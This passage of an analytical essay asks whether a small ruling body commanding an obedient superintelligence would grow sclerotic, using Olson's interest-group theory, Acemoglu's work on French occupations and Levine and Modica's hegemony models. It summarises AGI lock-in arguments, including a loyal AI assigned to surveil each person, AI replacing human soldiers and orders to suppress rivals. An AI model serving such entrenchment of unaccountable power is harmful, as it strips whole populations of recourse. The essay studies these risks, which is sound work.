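The superintelligence could also make private promises enforceable. Two members might each instruct it to hand over a house or a share of their income to the other if they break their word. Unlike the cement managers, they wouldn't need to trust each other, so they could trade favours over twenty years without putting them all into one public order.

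Members' ability to collude depends heavily on whether the superintelligence keeps their conversations with it private. If any member may ask it what the others have been asking, plotting in secret will be very difficult. If not, eight members can plan against the other seven for years, while the seven consult the same superintelligence and learn nothing of the plan. A majority that already had such plans would presumably vote for privacy.

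Separate access would thus probably expose some of the worst waste but make the surviving bargains more durable. If the superintelligence took only collective orders, members would know less but would also be worse at colluding. It isn't obvious which arrangement would lead to more sclerosis, since that would depend mainly on whether members used private access to question old privileges or to arrange new ones.

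### Whether faster advice would shorten delays

Olson's sixth implication was that coalitions decide slowly because their members must bargain over a crowded agenda. Faster advice would help whenever the members want a decision and are only waiting for a study, a draft or terms everybody can accept. If a flood threatened all fifteen of their provinces, they might have a plan within the hour.

Instant studies help much less when a member gains from the delay. With the new building material, suppose one member's province receives 3 units a year until the body decides what will replace the old fixed shares. That province gains 3 units from every year of argument. If the decision would have taken one year of study and nine years of argument, instant studies reduce the wait from ten years to nine.

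A member who wants to delay a decision could no longer do so by asking for another study. Human officials might take six months to complete one, but the superintelligence would finish it almost immediately. He would have to keep the subject off the agenda or rely on a rule that requires his consent. If he has private access to the superintelligence, he could also ask it for a new objection every week. Each objection might be sound, and his colleagues would have to decide whether to hear it.

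The superintelligence might be able to end the argument by announcing the least that each side would accept. But a member who hopes to get 20 and would settle for 5 will not want his colleagues to know that, and he can vote against any order that would reveal it. If seven allies with secrets of their own vote with him, the order will fail.

### Collusion among the rulers

If this reasoning is right, under an obedient superintelligence the rulers would collude with each other, rather than their subordinates colluding against them. Soviet managers agreed on what to hide from Moscow. The members of the commanding body have nobody above them to deceive, but they could agree on what the superintelligence must not investigate or must not tell their colleagues.

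Harrison notes that a few of the most important Soviet ministers both belonged to the ruling group and represented producers' interests. Stalin worried enough about his colleagues' loyalty to imprison the wife of Molotov, one of his closest associates, and he invited Molotov to frequent meetings to keep watch on him.

Harrison argues that a dictator's agent will cheat when he can steal something worth more than his share of what it would earn for the regime. A member of the commanding body could face the same temptation. If a stretch of coast will bring the body 30 units over the years, his one-fifteenth share is worth 2, so he gains by taking the coast for himself if it is worth more than 2 to him.

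The weakest premise is that the members would agree to leave such things uninvestigated. When all fifteen build palaces, each pays 5 units for something worth 1, so they would all gain by finding out and stopping. Any eight of them could order an inquiry. Secrecy is more attractive to a majority that shares eight projects costing 1.5 units each, but each of its members gains only 0.2 units by keeping the secret, and the other seven need only one defector to order an inquiry.

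Members would therefore need a stronger motive than a slightly larger income to keep an agreement going. They might fear losing their seats or their rank, or each might have something to hide from the others. A member could then prefer not to know what his colleagues were taking if that kept them from learning about him. Whether fifteen rulers would feel this way for centuries depends on their fears and their rules, and we can infer little about either from how Soviet factory managers behaved.

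## Whether defeat or disaster could still break the coalitions

Olson expected an organised group to last more or less indefinitely unless a violent upheaval destroyed it. Under the commanding body, an upheaval could fail to break the coalitions. It might never reach the fifteen members, who have no enemy able to defeat them, or it might reach them but leave their bargains intact, so that only the people outside the chamber suffer.

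### Germany and Japan after 1945

Olson wrote in Resources that totalitarian rule and Allied occupation had together destroyed the old interest groups in Germany and Japan, and that some of those founded later were relatively encompassing. He used this to explain the two countries' postwar booms. The dictatorships presumably did much of the destruction before the defeat, by banning independent associations or taking them over. The occupiers could then dismantle what the dictatorships had built, and for some years few groups existed to obstruct anything.

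Physical destruction plays no part in this explanation. Bombing a steelworks makes a country poorer, but it doesn't dissolve the steelmakers' association, which may lobby harder for money to rebuild. Defeat isn't necessary either. Olson also attributed the fast growth of South Korea and Taiwan to their years as Japanese colonies, when they couldn't develop independent organisations. The commanding body could likewise suppress groups among its subjects without a war, but it couldn't suppress a coalition of its own members that controlled eight votes.

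The political scientist Woodruff (2001), reviewing Olson's last book, called the argument about Germany and Japan "flatly absurd" to anyone who knew a little of their history. He gave no evidence for this passing remark, but some well-known episodes fit it. The American occupiers set out to break up the zaibatsu, the family-owned conglomerates that dominated Japanese industry, but during the 1950s many of the same firms regrouped around their old banks. In their zone of Germany, the Americans let anyone set up in a craft trade, but a West German law of 1953 restored the rule that a craftsman needed a master's certificate to run his own business.

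If important groups came back within ten years, they were active during much of the boom. Olson could answer that they came back weaker or broader than before, and two episodes can't settle that. But the episodes do suggest that people who remember how a cartel worked can rebuild it much faster than the original was built.

Woodruff disputes Olson's view that Mao's Cultural Revolution, a decade of officially encouraged attacks on officials and institutions from 1966, removed entrenched groups in China much as conquest did elsewhere. Olson blamed such groups for inflation and overinvestment. If the Cultural Revolution had removed them, Woodruff argues, China should afterwards have had less of both than the Soviet Union had under Brezhnev, but it had more. He also points out that Soviet ministries were already effective lobbies under Stalin. A ruler can evidently terrify individual officials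 without stopping their ministries from pursuing the same interests.

In Germany and Japan, the shock came from foreign armies that owed the local associations nothing. The commanding body faces no such outside force.

### German territories under French rule

The French occupations of Germany after 1792 allow a better comparison, because some neighbouring territories were not occupied. French armies took over much of western and northern Germany. They abolished the guilds, which controlled entry to most trades, and ended many legal privileges of the nobility and clergy.

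Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues (2011), in *The Consequences of Radical Reform*, used these occupations as a natural experiment. They argue that France chose its targets for defence and ideology, not for their economic prospects, so that later differences in growth could reveal the effect of the reforms. They compared 19 German territories by the number of years each had spent under French rule, which ranged from none to 19. Their main measure of prosperity was the percentage of people living in towns of more than 5,000. For the 13 territories west of the river Elbe, which are the most alike, the averages were:

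| Year | Territories under French rule | Other territories |
|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| 1800 | 11.8 | 8.5 |
| 1850 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| 1875 | 28.7 | 22.2 |
| 1900 | 43.6 | 35.6 |

The occupied territories' lead in urban share grew from about 3 percentage points in 1800 to 8 in 1900, with nearly all of the increase after 1850. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the reforms mattered most once there was new industry for people to enter. In proportional terms, however, the urban share grew slightly more in the other territories, 4.2 times over the century against 3.7 times in the occupied ones.

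After allowing for lasting differences between territories, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that each year of French rule had added 0.63 percentage points to the urban share of the population by 1900, or about 12 points for the Rhineland, which France held for 19 years. The standard error is 0.41, so the estimate for 1900 alone could easily be due to chance. The estimates for 1850, 1875 and 1900 are jointly close to statistical significance, but only when larger territories are given more weight.

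To test whether the reforms were responsible, they also built an index from equality before a written civil code, the end of serfdom, agrarian reform and the abolition of guilds. A territory's score is the average number of years these four reforms had been in force. They predicted each score from French rule and then related urbanisation to the predicted score. A score ten points higher was associated with an urban share of the population about 3 percentage points higher.

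The aftermath of Napoleon's fall bears more directly on coalitions. Most of the Rhineland passed to Prussia, and a new local elite that had gained from the reforms fought successfully to keep the French codes. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old ruling families returned and reversed most of the changes. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, Brunswick abolished its guilds in 1808, restored them in 1815 and abolished them again only in 1864. An occupier had removed the guilds, but the people who wanted them back had survived and regained power.

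Kopsidis and Bromley (2016), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, dispute much of this chronology. They changed 31 of 57 reform dates, including moving the abolition of Brunswick's guilds to 1821, and dropped serfdom from the index because it had practically disappeared from most of these places before the French came. With these changes, the average score in 1850 is 32.8 for the occupied territories, 28.5 for the others west of the Elbe and 32.0 for those to the east, compared with 32.4, 16.3 and 25.1 in Acemoglu and colleagues' version. If Kopsidis and Bromley are right, the unoccupied territories reformed almost as early as the occupied ones, which leaves little difference in reform to explain the growth of towns.

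They also doubt that a few years of foreign law could change much fifty years later, since most people in the occupied territories had lived under French rule for six years or less. They put the share at 86 per cent, but the population figures in their own table give about 64. They think coal explains the growth better, because several regions began mining it on a large scale soon after 1840. Acemoglu and colleagues had already found that leaving out the Ruhr, the best-known coal region, hardly changed their estimate, but other regions had coal too.

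In *Can Institutional Transplants Work?*, Edwards (2021) re-examined data on 447 Prussian counties. Of the 238 that France had controlled, 204 were in the west, which was already more advanced before the French arrived. Around 1800, 9.7 per cent of people in western Prussia worked in manufacturing, compared with 3.6 per cent in the east, although almost the same share lived in towns. Urbanisation was therefore a poor guide to prosperity. Once Edwards allowed for regional differences, he found no favourable effect of French rule. Acemoglu and colleagues had also allowed for longitude and found that the effect grew, but Edwards considers their data too coarse to answer the question.

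The French occupations show fairly clearly that an outsider with an army can abolish a guild by decree. It is much less certain that this made anyone richer, and the occupations also brought plunder and war. The useful lesson for the commanding body is probably the one from Brunswick, that a shock ends a privilege permanently only if its former holders don't return to power.

### Crises that force a bargain

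Prussia's own reforms suggest that a shock can help reform without replacing the government. According to Edwards, Prussians had been debating the abolition of serfdom and the deregulation of trade since the later eighteenth century. France defeated Prussia in 1806, and Prussia soon lost nearly half its territory. It formally abolished serfdom in 1807 and ended the guilds' restrictive powers in 1810. But the landlords survived, and it took until about 1850 for the serfs to escape forced labour and gain ownership of land.

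In 1991 the economists Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen offered a general explanation of why such reforms are delayed for so long. In their model, a government covers its deficit by printing money. Everyone suffers from the inflation and knows that taxes must rise, but each of two groups wants the other to pay most of the tax. Neither knows exactly how much the other is suffering, so both hold out until the group that finds the delay more painful gives in and accepts the larger share. Economists call this a war of attrition.

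A simplified version shows what determines the delay. Let *D* be the extra burden on the side that gives way, and let *c* be what each year of stalemate costs each side. A side gains by waiting another year if the chance that its opponent gives way, multiplied by *D*, is greater than *c*. When the two sides are evenly matched, each therefore gives way at a yearly rate of *c* / *D*, and the average delay is

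*D* / (2 × *c*).

Suppose the side that gives way loses 60, and each side loses 3 for every year of stalemate. The reform then takes ten years on average. If a crisis raises the yearly loss to 30, the average delay falls to one year. The two sides are no better off, because each still expects to lose 30 by waiting, but everyone else gets the reform nine years earlier on average. Drazen and Vittorio Grilli argued in 1993 that a crisis can therefore leave a society better off overall, despite the damage it does.

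An ordinary government eventually comes under this pressure because lenders refuse it money or its currency collapses. The commanding body has no lenders, and the superintelligence can supply nearly everything it needs. Suppose each faction loses the equivalent of 0.03 for every year of stalemate, while the loser would still give up 60. The average delay is then a thousand years. Wealth lengthens the delay only if the prize keeps its value while the yearly loss from waiting shrinks, as might happen when the factions are fighting over rank or seats. If they were fighting over ordinary goods, both would shrink together and the delay would stay about the same.

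The effect of a crisis also depends on who suffers. A famine in the weaver's province may not harm the members, in which case it won't make them settle their quarrel any sooner. If an epidemic threatened their own children, they might settle within the week. But both factions would still exist afterwards, with their votes and other privileges, so the crisis could force one decision while leaving the body as sclerotic as before.

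### The shocks that used to end regimes

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) ask why no regime has lasted forever and whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change that. They define AGI as an AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that it would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, though they don't claim that anyone will. They are especially confident that this is possible for a civilisation that stays on Earth, since it could last that long even in complete stagnation. On this view, sclerosis needn't shorten the commanding body's life.

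Finnveden and colleagues discuss four past sources of instability, beginning with foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because Germany lost a war. They also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system when they saw richer and happier societies abroad. A world government would face neither danger. They think such a government is feasible, and that the lack of one so far is little evidence against this because the technology to run it is recent.

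This argument holds only if somebody unites the world and keeps it united. People who left for another planet could found a rival, so the government would have to prevent unauthorised space travel or occupy the available places itself. The commanding body is assumed to start without a rival, but it would have to keep working to prevent one from emerging.

Ageing and death are harder to rule out, since the fifteen members do grow old. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Finnveden and colleagues reply that medicine might end ageing, and that an AI wouldn't age in any case. With copies in many places, it would also survive the loss of any one machine. They also cite an estimate by Anders Sandberg that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, rulers usually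 lose power for other reasons, and ending ageing would add less stability than one might expect.

Members of the imagined body do die, but their deaths do little to weaken the coalitions. Seats usually fall vacant one at a time, and the other fourteen members can explain the existing bargains to the newcomer. An accident that killed all fifteen at once would end their private understandings, but their standing orders would remain in force, and their successors would probably come from the same families, professions and provinces.

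New technology has also changed who holds power and what people believe. Finnveden and colleagues mention farming, which favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would stop once a civilisation had invented every major technology. They argue that even before then, no invention is likely to let a powerless faction overthrow a dominant one that controls as many loyal AI systems as it wants.

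An invention could still lead people to want a different government. A government that wanted to keep power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone would then have to give up at least one of these aims. The commanding body avoids this conflict if it never promised to obey anyone.

But an invention can ruin a coalition without overthrowing a government. A new bridge, for example, can make ferry licences worthless while the harbour council stays in office. This seems the most likely way for technology to break up privileges under the commanding body, and nothing in *AGI and Lock-in* rules it out. However, the superintelligence would do the inventing, so the ferry operators' allies on the body could vote against the bridge. They would have had no such vote over an invention made in another country, such as a printing press in a neighbouring kingdom.

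Finnveden and colleagues describe two forms of rebellion. In one, soldiers or police turn on a government or stand aside while others do. In the other, rebels win even though the government's supporters stay loyal. If loyal AI systems do all the essential work, no human soldier is in a position to defect. To deal with everyone else, the government could assign an AI to watch each person. They estimate that in 2022, renting computing power probably similar to or greater than a human brain's cost about $10 an hour, or roughly $88,000 a year for each person watched. The price of computation has fallen at least sixfold every decade. At that rate, the yearly cost would be about $2,400 after twenty years, and they also expect AI to make societies far richer.

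All this depends on the systems staying loyal, which the imagined case assumes. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty, because a single attack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised. Even an obedient system cannot prevent eight members from expelling the other seven. An expulsion would certainly affect the body itself, and it might end the privileges of the seven members' friends. But the eight would preserve their own friends' privileges, and perhaps share out what the losers had held.

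The comparison between this dominant institution and the commanding body is imperfect, because Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that keeps trying to survive and is competent at it. A sclerotic body may need a year to agree on a response to a threat that its standing orders don't cover. The members all want to stay in power, so they would probably agree about an obvious attack. A slow danger, or one that hurt some members' friends and helped other members' friends, could get much further before eight of them acted. Sclerosis might therefore make the body more vulnerable, though whoever defeated it might be much worse.

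### Natural catastrophe

A natural disaster could break the coalitions without a military defeat. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. At a constant rate, the risk over three hundred years would be about 0.03 per cent. Smaller disasters are far more common, but a local one can't destroy records and machines that exist in many places.

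They think an AI civilisation would survive most global disasters. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption kills mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and destroys crops for several years. Machines can run on nuclear power or stored energy in the meantime, and disease doesn't affect them.

People have none of these protections, which reverses Olson's mechanism. In his theory, an upheaval helps when it destroys organisations but leaves most of the population alive to start again. A plague under the commanding body could kill half the population and leave every standing order in force. The superintelligence would keep reserving a third of the coast for the old families even if only one child from those families survived.

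A disaster might still weaken a coalition by killing most of its members or making its privilege pointless. If the sea permanently flooded the coast, the old families would have nothing left to defend there. But they might well ask for land further inland as compensation, and their friends on the body could grant it. The people already living inland would then lose land on top of any harm the flood had done them.

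### The arrival of superintelligence as a shock

The biggest shock to the coalitions may come at the start, with the arrival of AI. Max Molden, writing for Econlib in 2026, suggests that AI could clear out interest groups without a war. His example is German tax consultants, who make their living from the tax system's complexity and so have a reason to oppose simpler rules. If AI can prepare a tax return for almost nothing, the consultants lose their income and with it the money they spend on lobbying, which makes reform politically possible.

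Molden acknowledges that the consultants will notice the threat to their income and may ask for a law that makes a return invalid until a certified human has approved it. If they earn 100 a year and expect AI to reduce this to 10, a rule that protected them for only five years would be worth up to 450, so they might spend far more on winning it than they normally spend on lobbying. They are also strongest at the start, while they still have their old income.

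Most lobbies might therefore have no time to obtain such a law if a superintelligence arrived within months, but if it developed over twenty years, they could protect one profession after another.

It would also destroy some privileges and leave others alone. Tax consultants would lose their rents, but a family that owns a harbour would keep its rents. Groups with a legal monopoly would keep theirs for as long as the law lasted.

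Much would depend on who took the fifteen seats. In 1815 the guilds came back where the old rulers did. If the founding members included ministers, generals and owners of large companies, they could write their friends' privileges into the body's first standing orders, and the clearing of old coalitions would end almost as soon as it began. Founders without such ties could start with almost no privileges in place. In that case the shock would meet both requirements, since it would reach the rulers by creating them and would remove at least some of the old coalitions.

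A clearing of the old interest groups could hardly happen twice, because later inventions would come from a system the body already controlled, and its members could decide which ones to use. New groups would start to form among people with plenty of free time and some memory of how the old associations worked. Even a complete clearing at the start would give the body perhaps a few good generations out of several centuries.

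### Who would rebuild

Germany and Japan recovered with a lot of outside help. The occupying powers had working farms, factories and governments, and they could send food while the defeated countries reorganised. The French also brought a ready-made legal system to the Rhineland. A body that rules everywhere has no other country to help it recover. If a shock breaks that body, every farm, court and hospital under it may fail at the same time, with nobody outside to replace them.

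If the shock killed the body's members and destroyed the rules for choosing new ones but spared the superintelligence, it would go on executing its last orders. The coalitions' privileges, such as the physicians' rule and the governors' shares, would stay in force even if all the coalitions' members had died, and nobody would have the authority to repeal them.

If the shock disabled the superintelligence but spared the people, the standing orders would lose their force at once. This would clear away the coalitions more thoroughly than any defeat Olson described, but it would also stop the farms. After three centuries, few people may know how to grow food without the machines, and a city would have only days or weeks to learn. If enough people survived the first winter, they might eventually found a freer and more adaptable society.

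A useful shock would have to destroy the bargains and the orders protecting them, but spare the food supply and leave somebody with enough authority to give new instructions. The damage from a war or an asteroid impact isn't that selective. Finnveden and colleagues expect that destroying a dominant institution by force would take worldwide destruction, because the institution could keep copies of everything important all over the Earth. An attack on that scale would also have to reach the places where the weaver and her neighbours live, and they could not be restored from copies.

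## Whether outside competition could return

Outside competition can reduce the value of a privilege without a war. If a town's weavers have the sole right to sell cloth there, and the town then lets in cloth from elsewhere, the weavers lose their customers even though their guild survives. Olson saw this kind of competition as the main alternative to upheaval.

Rival governments apply a different kind of pressure by threatening the rulers themselves, who may lose territory or power if their country falls behind. At first, the body that commands the superintelligence faces neither kind of pressure.

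### Wider markets

Olson's examples in Resources are places that grew fast after their markets widened. The German states formed a customs union, the Zollverein, in 1834 and later became one country. Japan began to grow rapidly after the Meiji Restoration of 1867–68, when a central government replaced the shogun and the local lords. The six founders of the European Common Market grew fast in the 1960s. Olson writes that Britain's commercial revolution began after strong monarchs had replaced a patchwork of fiefs and half-independent towns.

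In preindustrial Europe and Japan, the main groups with something to lose were the guilds. Once people could buy goods made outside their own town, more efficient industries grew up in villages, suburbs and new towns where guilds had no authority. The guilds would have liked the government to suppress these industries, but a larger jurisdiction now set economic policy, and they had no lobby large enough to influence it.

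Suppose a ban on outside cloth is worth 50 coins to each of forty master weavers, and persuading the town council costs 30. Any one master would gain even if he paid the full 30 himself. The town then joins a union of three hundred towns. Only the union's government can now restrict imports, and persuading it costs 3,000. The ban is worth only 2,000 to the forty masters together, so their guild gives up. The guilds of all three hundred towns could easily afford the cost together, but they have 12,000 masters, and each would rather let the others pay.

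Olson says that the larger lobbies could not form quickly. They might still form eventually, in which case a wider market would give a country some good decades before the old problem returned.

His examples are suggestive but don't isolate this effect. Spain and Japan also grew very fast in the 1960s without belonging to the Common Market. Japan after 1868 had a wider market, but fear of the Western powers whose warships had forced the country open also put pressure on its new rulers. According to Ogilvie's *The Economics of Guilds* (2014), guilds gradually weakened after 1500 in some European societies but survived long past 1800 in others. Political protection probably explains some of this difference, since guilds often shared their gains with the rulers who enforced their privileges. A wider market therefore adds little competition if the new government continues to enforce an existing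 monopoly.

The commanding body can't join a wider market because it already governs the widest one. Its creation would have been the last such widening. National lobbies might have needed a generation to adapt, but they might also have adapted quickly, since a lobby has to win over only eight people and doesn't need a worldwide organisation if it has a family tie to one of them.

### Rulers who fear their neighbours

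In the second mechanism, a state that wastes its strength loses land to a stronger one. Levine and Modica (2013) modelled this process in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony and the Power of the State* and found that it tends to end in hegemony, in which one state controls a whole region.

In their model, several societies compete for a fixed amount of land, and at most one unit of land changes hands in each period. Officials would rather spend money on jewellery than on swords, but they build up state power because it helps them collect the taxes that pay for the jewellery. Outsiders, who are protected by a sea or a desert, can harm any state in the region.

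Let *H* be the total power of a state that holds all the land, and *A* the strength of the outsiders. In the two-society version of the model, the state's safety depends on the ratio

*R* = (*A* + *H*) / *A*.

If *R* is above a threshold *T*, the state's chance of losing a unit of land in any period is

*p* × *ε*^(*R* − *T*),

where *p* is less than one half and *ε* is a small number. At or below the threshold, the chance is simply *p*. With invented values of 5 for *H*, 2 for *T*, 0.25 for *p* and 0.1 for *ε*, the results are:

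| Strength of outsiders | Ratio *R* | Chance of losing land in one period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 1 in 40 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 in 40,000 |

As the outsiders' strength approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and the chance of losing land disappears. The commanding body would be at that extreme because it has no outsiders.

Levine and Modica's main result is that when outsiders are weak and serious shocks are rare, a single state rules nearly all the time. This is the most powerful state, which may not be the one that governs best. In their simple example, this state has inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare.

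The historical record fits the first part fairly well. By Levine and Modica's count, a hegemonic state ruled China for about 72 per cent of the 2,234 years after 221 BCE, ancient Egypt for 87 per cent of 1,617 years, and Persia for 84 per cent of 1,201 years. The big exceptions are India and Europe after Rome. In the model, both are due to outsiders, such as the Vikings and later the English in Europe, and invaders from central Asia in India.

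These percentages can cover more than one set of rulers. The Chinese count includes several dynasties, and the longest unbroken one in it, the T'ang, ruled for 288 years. Even the great empires changed rulers at least every few centuries, while the commanding body is assumed to avoid such changes.

A rival's return wouldn't necessarily bring useful competition either. *Survival of the Weakest* (Levine and Modica 2022) revises the model to distinguish extractive states, where a military elite takes a lot from the commercial elite, from inclusive ones, where it takes less. With few outsiders, an extractive hegemony usually results, whatever the military technology. With strong outsiders, several states survive, but they are inclusive only if fortifications are weak and the military elite takes little enough that merchants will fight to defend their state. Levine and Modica think cannon made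 this possible in Europe by making castle walls less useful. India also had competing states, but they were extractive and produced relatively little innovation.

Levine and Modica rely on other scholars for the link from inclusive rivals to innovation. Their model explains which states survive, but it doesn't measure whether the survivors have fewer guilds.

### Unified China and divided Europe

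Over their long histories, China usually had one government and Europe had many. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) attributes this difference to the direction of threats. China faced severe attacks from the steppe to its north, which a single large state was best able to resist. Europe faced smaller threats from several sides, and one distant capital had trouble defending every frontier.

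They tested this with Chinese records covering about two thousand years, decade by decade. Each additional nomadic attack per decade was associated with a 6.3 to 8.3 percentage point increase in the long-run probability of political unity. Levine and Modica object that India also faced a threat from one direction but stayed divided.

Unity had an advantage, because an empire without neighbours to fight needed fewer soldiers and could tax its people less. According to Ko and colleagues, the average European paid taxes worth 58 grams of silver in 1750, while the average Chinese person paid 11.8 grams. The lower taxes helped the empire's population grow faster in peacetime.

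But unified China suffered worse disasters. Although it fought less often than Europe, it had five wars before 1750 with estimated death tolls above five million, and Europe had two. During the Mongol conquest, China's population fell by roughly 30 million. In Ko and colleagues' model, states that arm against each other end up protecting more of a continent from invaders than an empire does, because an empire defends only as much territory as it must to prevent a revolt. Ko and colleagues conjecture that these population collapses kept interrupting the growth of knowledge and may help explain why China didn't industrialise first.

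China's low taxes seem to contradict Levine and Modica's claim that hegemonies tax heavily. Their later paper offers a partial answer, that the level of taxes matters less than who benefits from them. For example, a merchant may prefer a high tax that pays for safe harbours to a low one that pays for a general's estate.

People under the commanding body can take little comfort from either explanation of the taxes. In Ko and colleagues' model, an empire lowers taxes because people it fails to protect might revolt, but the commanding body has no revolt to fear. The study is also of little use for understanding sclerosis, because China's weakness in it comes from invasion and collapse, and interest groups play no part.

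### Hanson's question about rot

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Robin Hanson asks whether a government without competitors would decay. He observes that some systems, such as the biosphere or an industry with many firms, keep innovating for a very long time, while others grow rigid, and he asks which kind global governance resembles.

Software is Hanson's clearest example of rot. Programmers add features in a hurry, parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other, and each further change gets harder to make. They can refactor, or reorganise, the program for a while, but they nearly always end up discarding a large program and writing a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems get tangled in a similar way, and that the emperor Justinian's simplification of Roman law was a refactoring.

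His other examples come from business. Old firms tend to grow more slowly than young ones, though they aren't more likely to die. Industries dominated by very few firms innovate less. He also blames strict, internationally coordinated regulation for the rising cost of nuclear power.

Only some of these examples involve Olson's mechanism. A program can rot even if one programmer wrote all of it and nobody lobbied for anything. Law probably rots in both ways, because lobbies add exceptions that then become hard to disentangle. An old firm may be slow because its departments protect their budgets, or because it has used up its best ideas. Industries with very few firms come closest to Olson's cartels, though they can also stagnate because a firm with no serious competitor has little reason to try.

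A superintelligence could untangle rules far better than it could remove the privileges they protect. If a change to one standing order affects ten thousand others, the superintelligence can work out all the effects and draft the corrections, so tangled rules need not stop a reform that the members want. But simplifying rules in this way does not change what they require. The superintelligence could reduce a century of rules about physicians to a single clear sentence, but that sentence would still require a licensed human to approve every treatment, a privilege that only eight votes could remove.

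Hanson connects rot with weakening competition, saying that as outside threats weaken, large political systems become freer to concentrate on internal conflict and rent-seeking, and governments to entrench themselves. He leaves open why some systems renew themselves and others decay, and whether keeping global governance simple and modular would be enough.

His example of old firms suggests part of an answer. An industry can stay vigorous while its firms slow down, as long as new firms keep replacing them. A permanent body that governs everyone is like an industry with one firm, so nothing replaces it when it slows down.

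In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, an informal online discussion, one participant argues that large organisations drift into dysfunction unless they face competition. A commenter doubts that the United States government would be much different without foreign competitors, because domestic politics keeps it stable. If the commenter is right, losing its rivals would do a democracy little harm, but the argument is less reassuring about fifteen rulers who answer to no voters.

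### Competence without good aims

Hanson later came to worry that a world government might be too competent, rather than that it would decay. *Beware Competent World Govt* considers what might happen if governments adopted futarchy, his proposal that people should choose goals and betting markets should choose the policies most likely to achieve them. If futarchy worked well, it might make a world government practical. But a government whose goals were to last as long as possible and please its residents could be very good at preventing rivals, even as its culture drifted towards extinction.

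The commanding body could be sclerotic and still face no outside competition. Sclerosis slows new decisions, but the body may be able to stay unrivalled through an order it has already given. Its members might need thirty years to agree on new rules for building materials while the superintelligence flawlessly carried out an old order to prevent rivals.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak government may have been a big reason past societies had so much competition. He expects more competent government to make some places much worse and others much better, and he expects this variety to help humanity adapt in the long run. That benefit depends on places being governed separately, because if a single body governed everywhere and chose badly, there would be no other government making better choices.

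### A split in the body

The closest potential rivals are the body's own members. A quarrel among them doesn't create a rival as long as the superintelligence recognises one majority, because no weapons or police will obey the outvoted members. The danger comes when two groups each have a claim to command the superintelligence.

Suppose a member dies, the other fourteen split seven to seven, and each side recognises a different successor, so that both claim eight votes. If the rules make clear which appointment is valid, the superintelligence follows that side and the dispute ends. If the rules are ambiguous, it might stop and wait, or its copies in different provinces might reach different conclusions and obey different people. The body could prevent most such splits with a precise rule for disputed seats, and it would have strong reason to write one early.

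A majority tired of arguing might also agree to divide the domain in two, with a separate superintelligence for each half. The halves would be real rivals, though probably not for long. In Levine and Modica's model, two states without strong outsiders tend to reunite, usually under the stronger one. Ko and colleagues argue that empires with two equally strong military centres behaved like several states or broke up into them. The body would therefore avoid giving any province a force equal to its own, and an obedient superintelligence would make this quite easy.

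### Distant settlements

Distance might bring back outside competition even though a quarrel couldn't. One participant in the *Brief Chat* argues that if people settle other worlds before a world government exists, the speed of light will divide them into competing factions forever. He therefore wants to forbid settlements until such a government can manage them, but he notes that only a world government could enforce the ban.

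Mars is too close for distance to make much difference, since a radio message takes at most about 22 minutes to get there. The nearest star beyond the Sun is a little over four light years away, so a question and its answer take about eight and a half years, and a member with a twenty-year term could complete only two such exchanges in succession.

A settlement that far away can't wait for instructions, so somebody or something there must be able to make decisions. If the local copy of the superintelligence obeys only the fifteen members at home, it can carry out their standing orders for centuries, and the settlers have no more chance of rebelling than the weaver does. The settlement could become a rival only if people there can give the copy their own orders.

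The body could prevent this by forbidding the voyage, and Hanson lists such a ban among his fears about world government. The members would lose little by it, because a settlement would take decades to send anything back. But the ban might fail if members customarily don't question each other's projects. A custom that let a member build a palace might also let him send his grandchildren to another star with a superintelligence that obeyed only them, and the ship could be far away before the other members asked about it.

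Even an independent settlement would put very little pressure on the body at home. Shipping cloth between stars makes no sense, so the settlement couldn't undersell a guild. It could send designs and ideas, but the body could order the superintelligence not to pass them on. An attack would take many years to arrive, and a commenter on the *Brief Chat* suggests that a star system may be much easier to defend than to attack.

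England could intervene in European wars because the sea protected it but its navy could still reach the continent. Interstellar distance would protect both sides about equally. The settlers might live under better rules, which would be good in itself, but the people at home would hardly benefit.

### Another civilisation

Competition could come from an alien civilisation, which the body had no part in creating and can't forbid. Another participant in the *Brief Chat* asks what would happen if an AI that governed humanity met an alien AI expanding from distant galaxies. Such a meeting would give the body a rival again, but nobody knows whether aliens exist.

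The mere possibility of contact with another civilisation would probably not restrain the members' self-interest. If they put the chance of contact at one in a thousand per century, a member with a twenty-year term has about one chance in five thousand of being in office when it happens, which is unlikely to persuade him to give up his palace. A visible threat might have more effect, but it could also make the body more centralised, as the threat from the steppe did for China in Ko and colleagues' account. A civilisation able to cross between galaxies might also destroy both the body and the people it rules.

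### Provinces that compete

The most practical source of competition would be one that the body allowed. Hanson points out that governments often use competition at smaller scales. The critic of large organisations in the *Brief Chat* would accept a world government only if its role were to coordinate smaller states, which would compete fiercely in trade, culture and athletics.

Suppose the commanding body lets each province write its own rules on trades and medicine, and lets people and goods cross every border. If one province keeps the physicians' two-day approval and its neighbour drops it, patients can go next door, and the weaver could leave too. This would restore Olson's first mechanism without war or space travel.

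Provinces would need a reason to compete for residents. American states want residents because they work and pay taxes, but under the body machines do the work, and a governor might be glad to see people leave. The body would have to reward provinces for attracting residents, perhaps by giving them building material in proportion to the number of people who chose to live there.

The competition could also threaten the body's own members. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) treats local politics as a source of competitive candidates for national leadership. A governor who had made her province the best place to live would be a strong candidate for a seat if the people had a say in who filled it. Sitting members could avoid her challenge by keeping the power of appointment to themselves.

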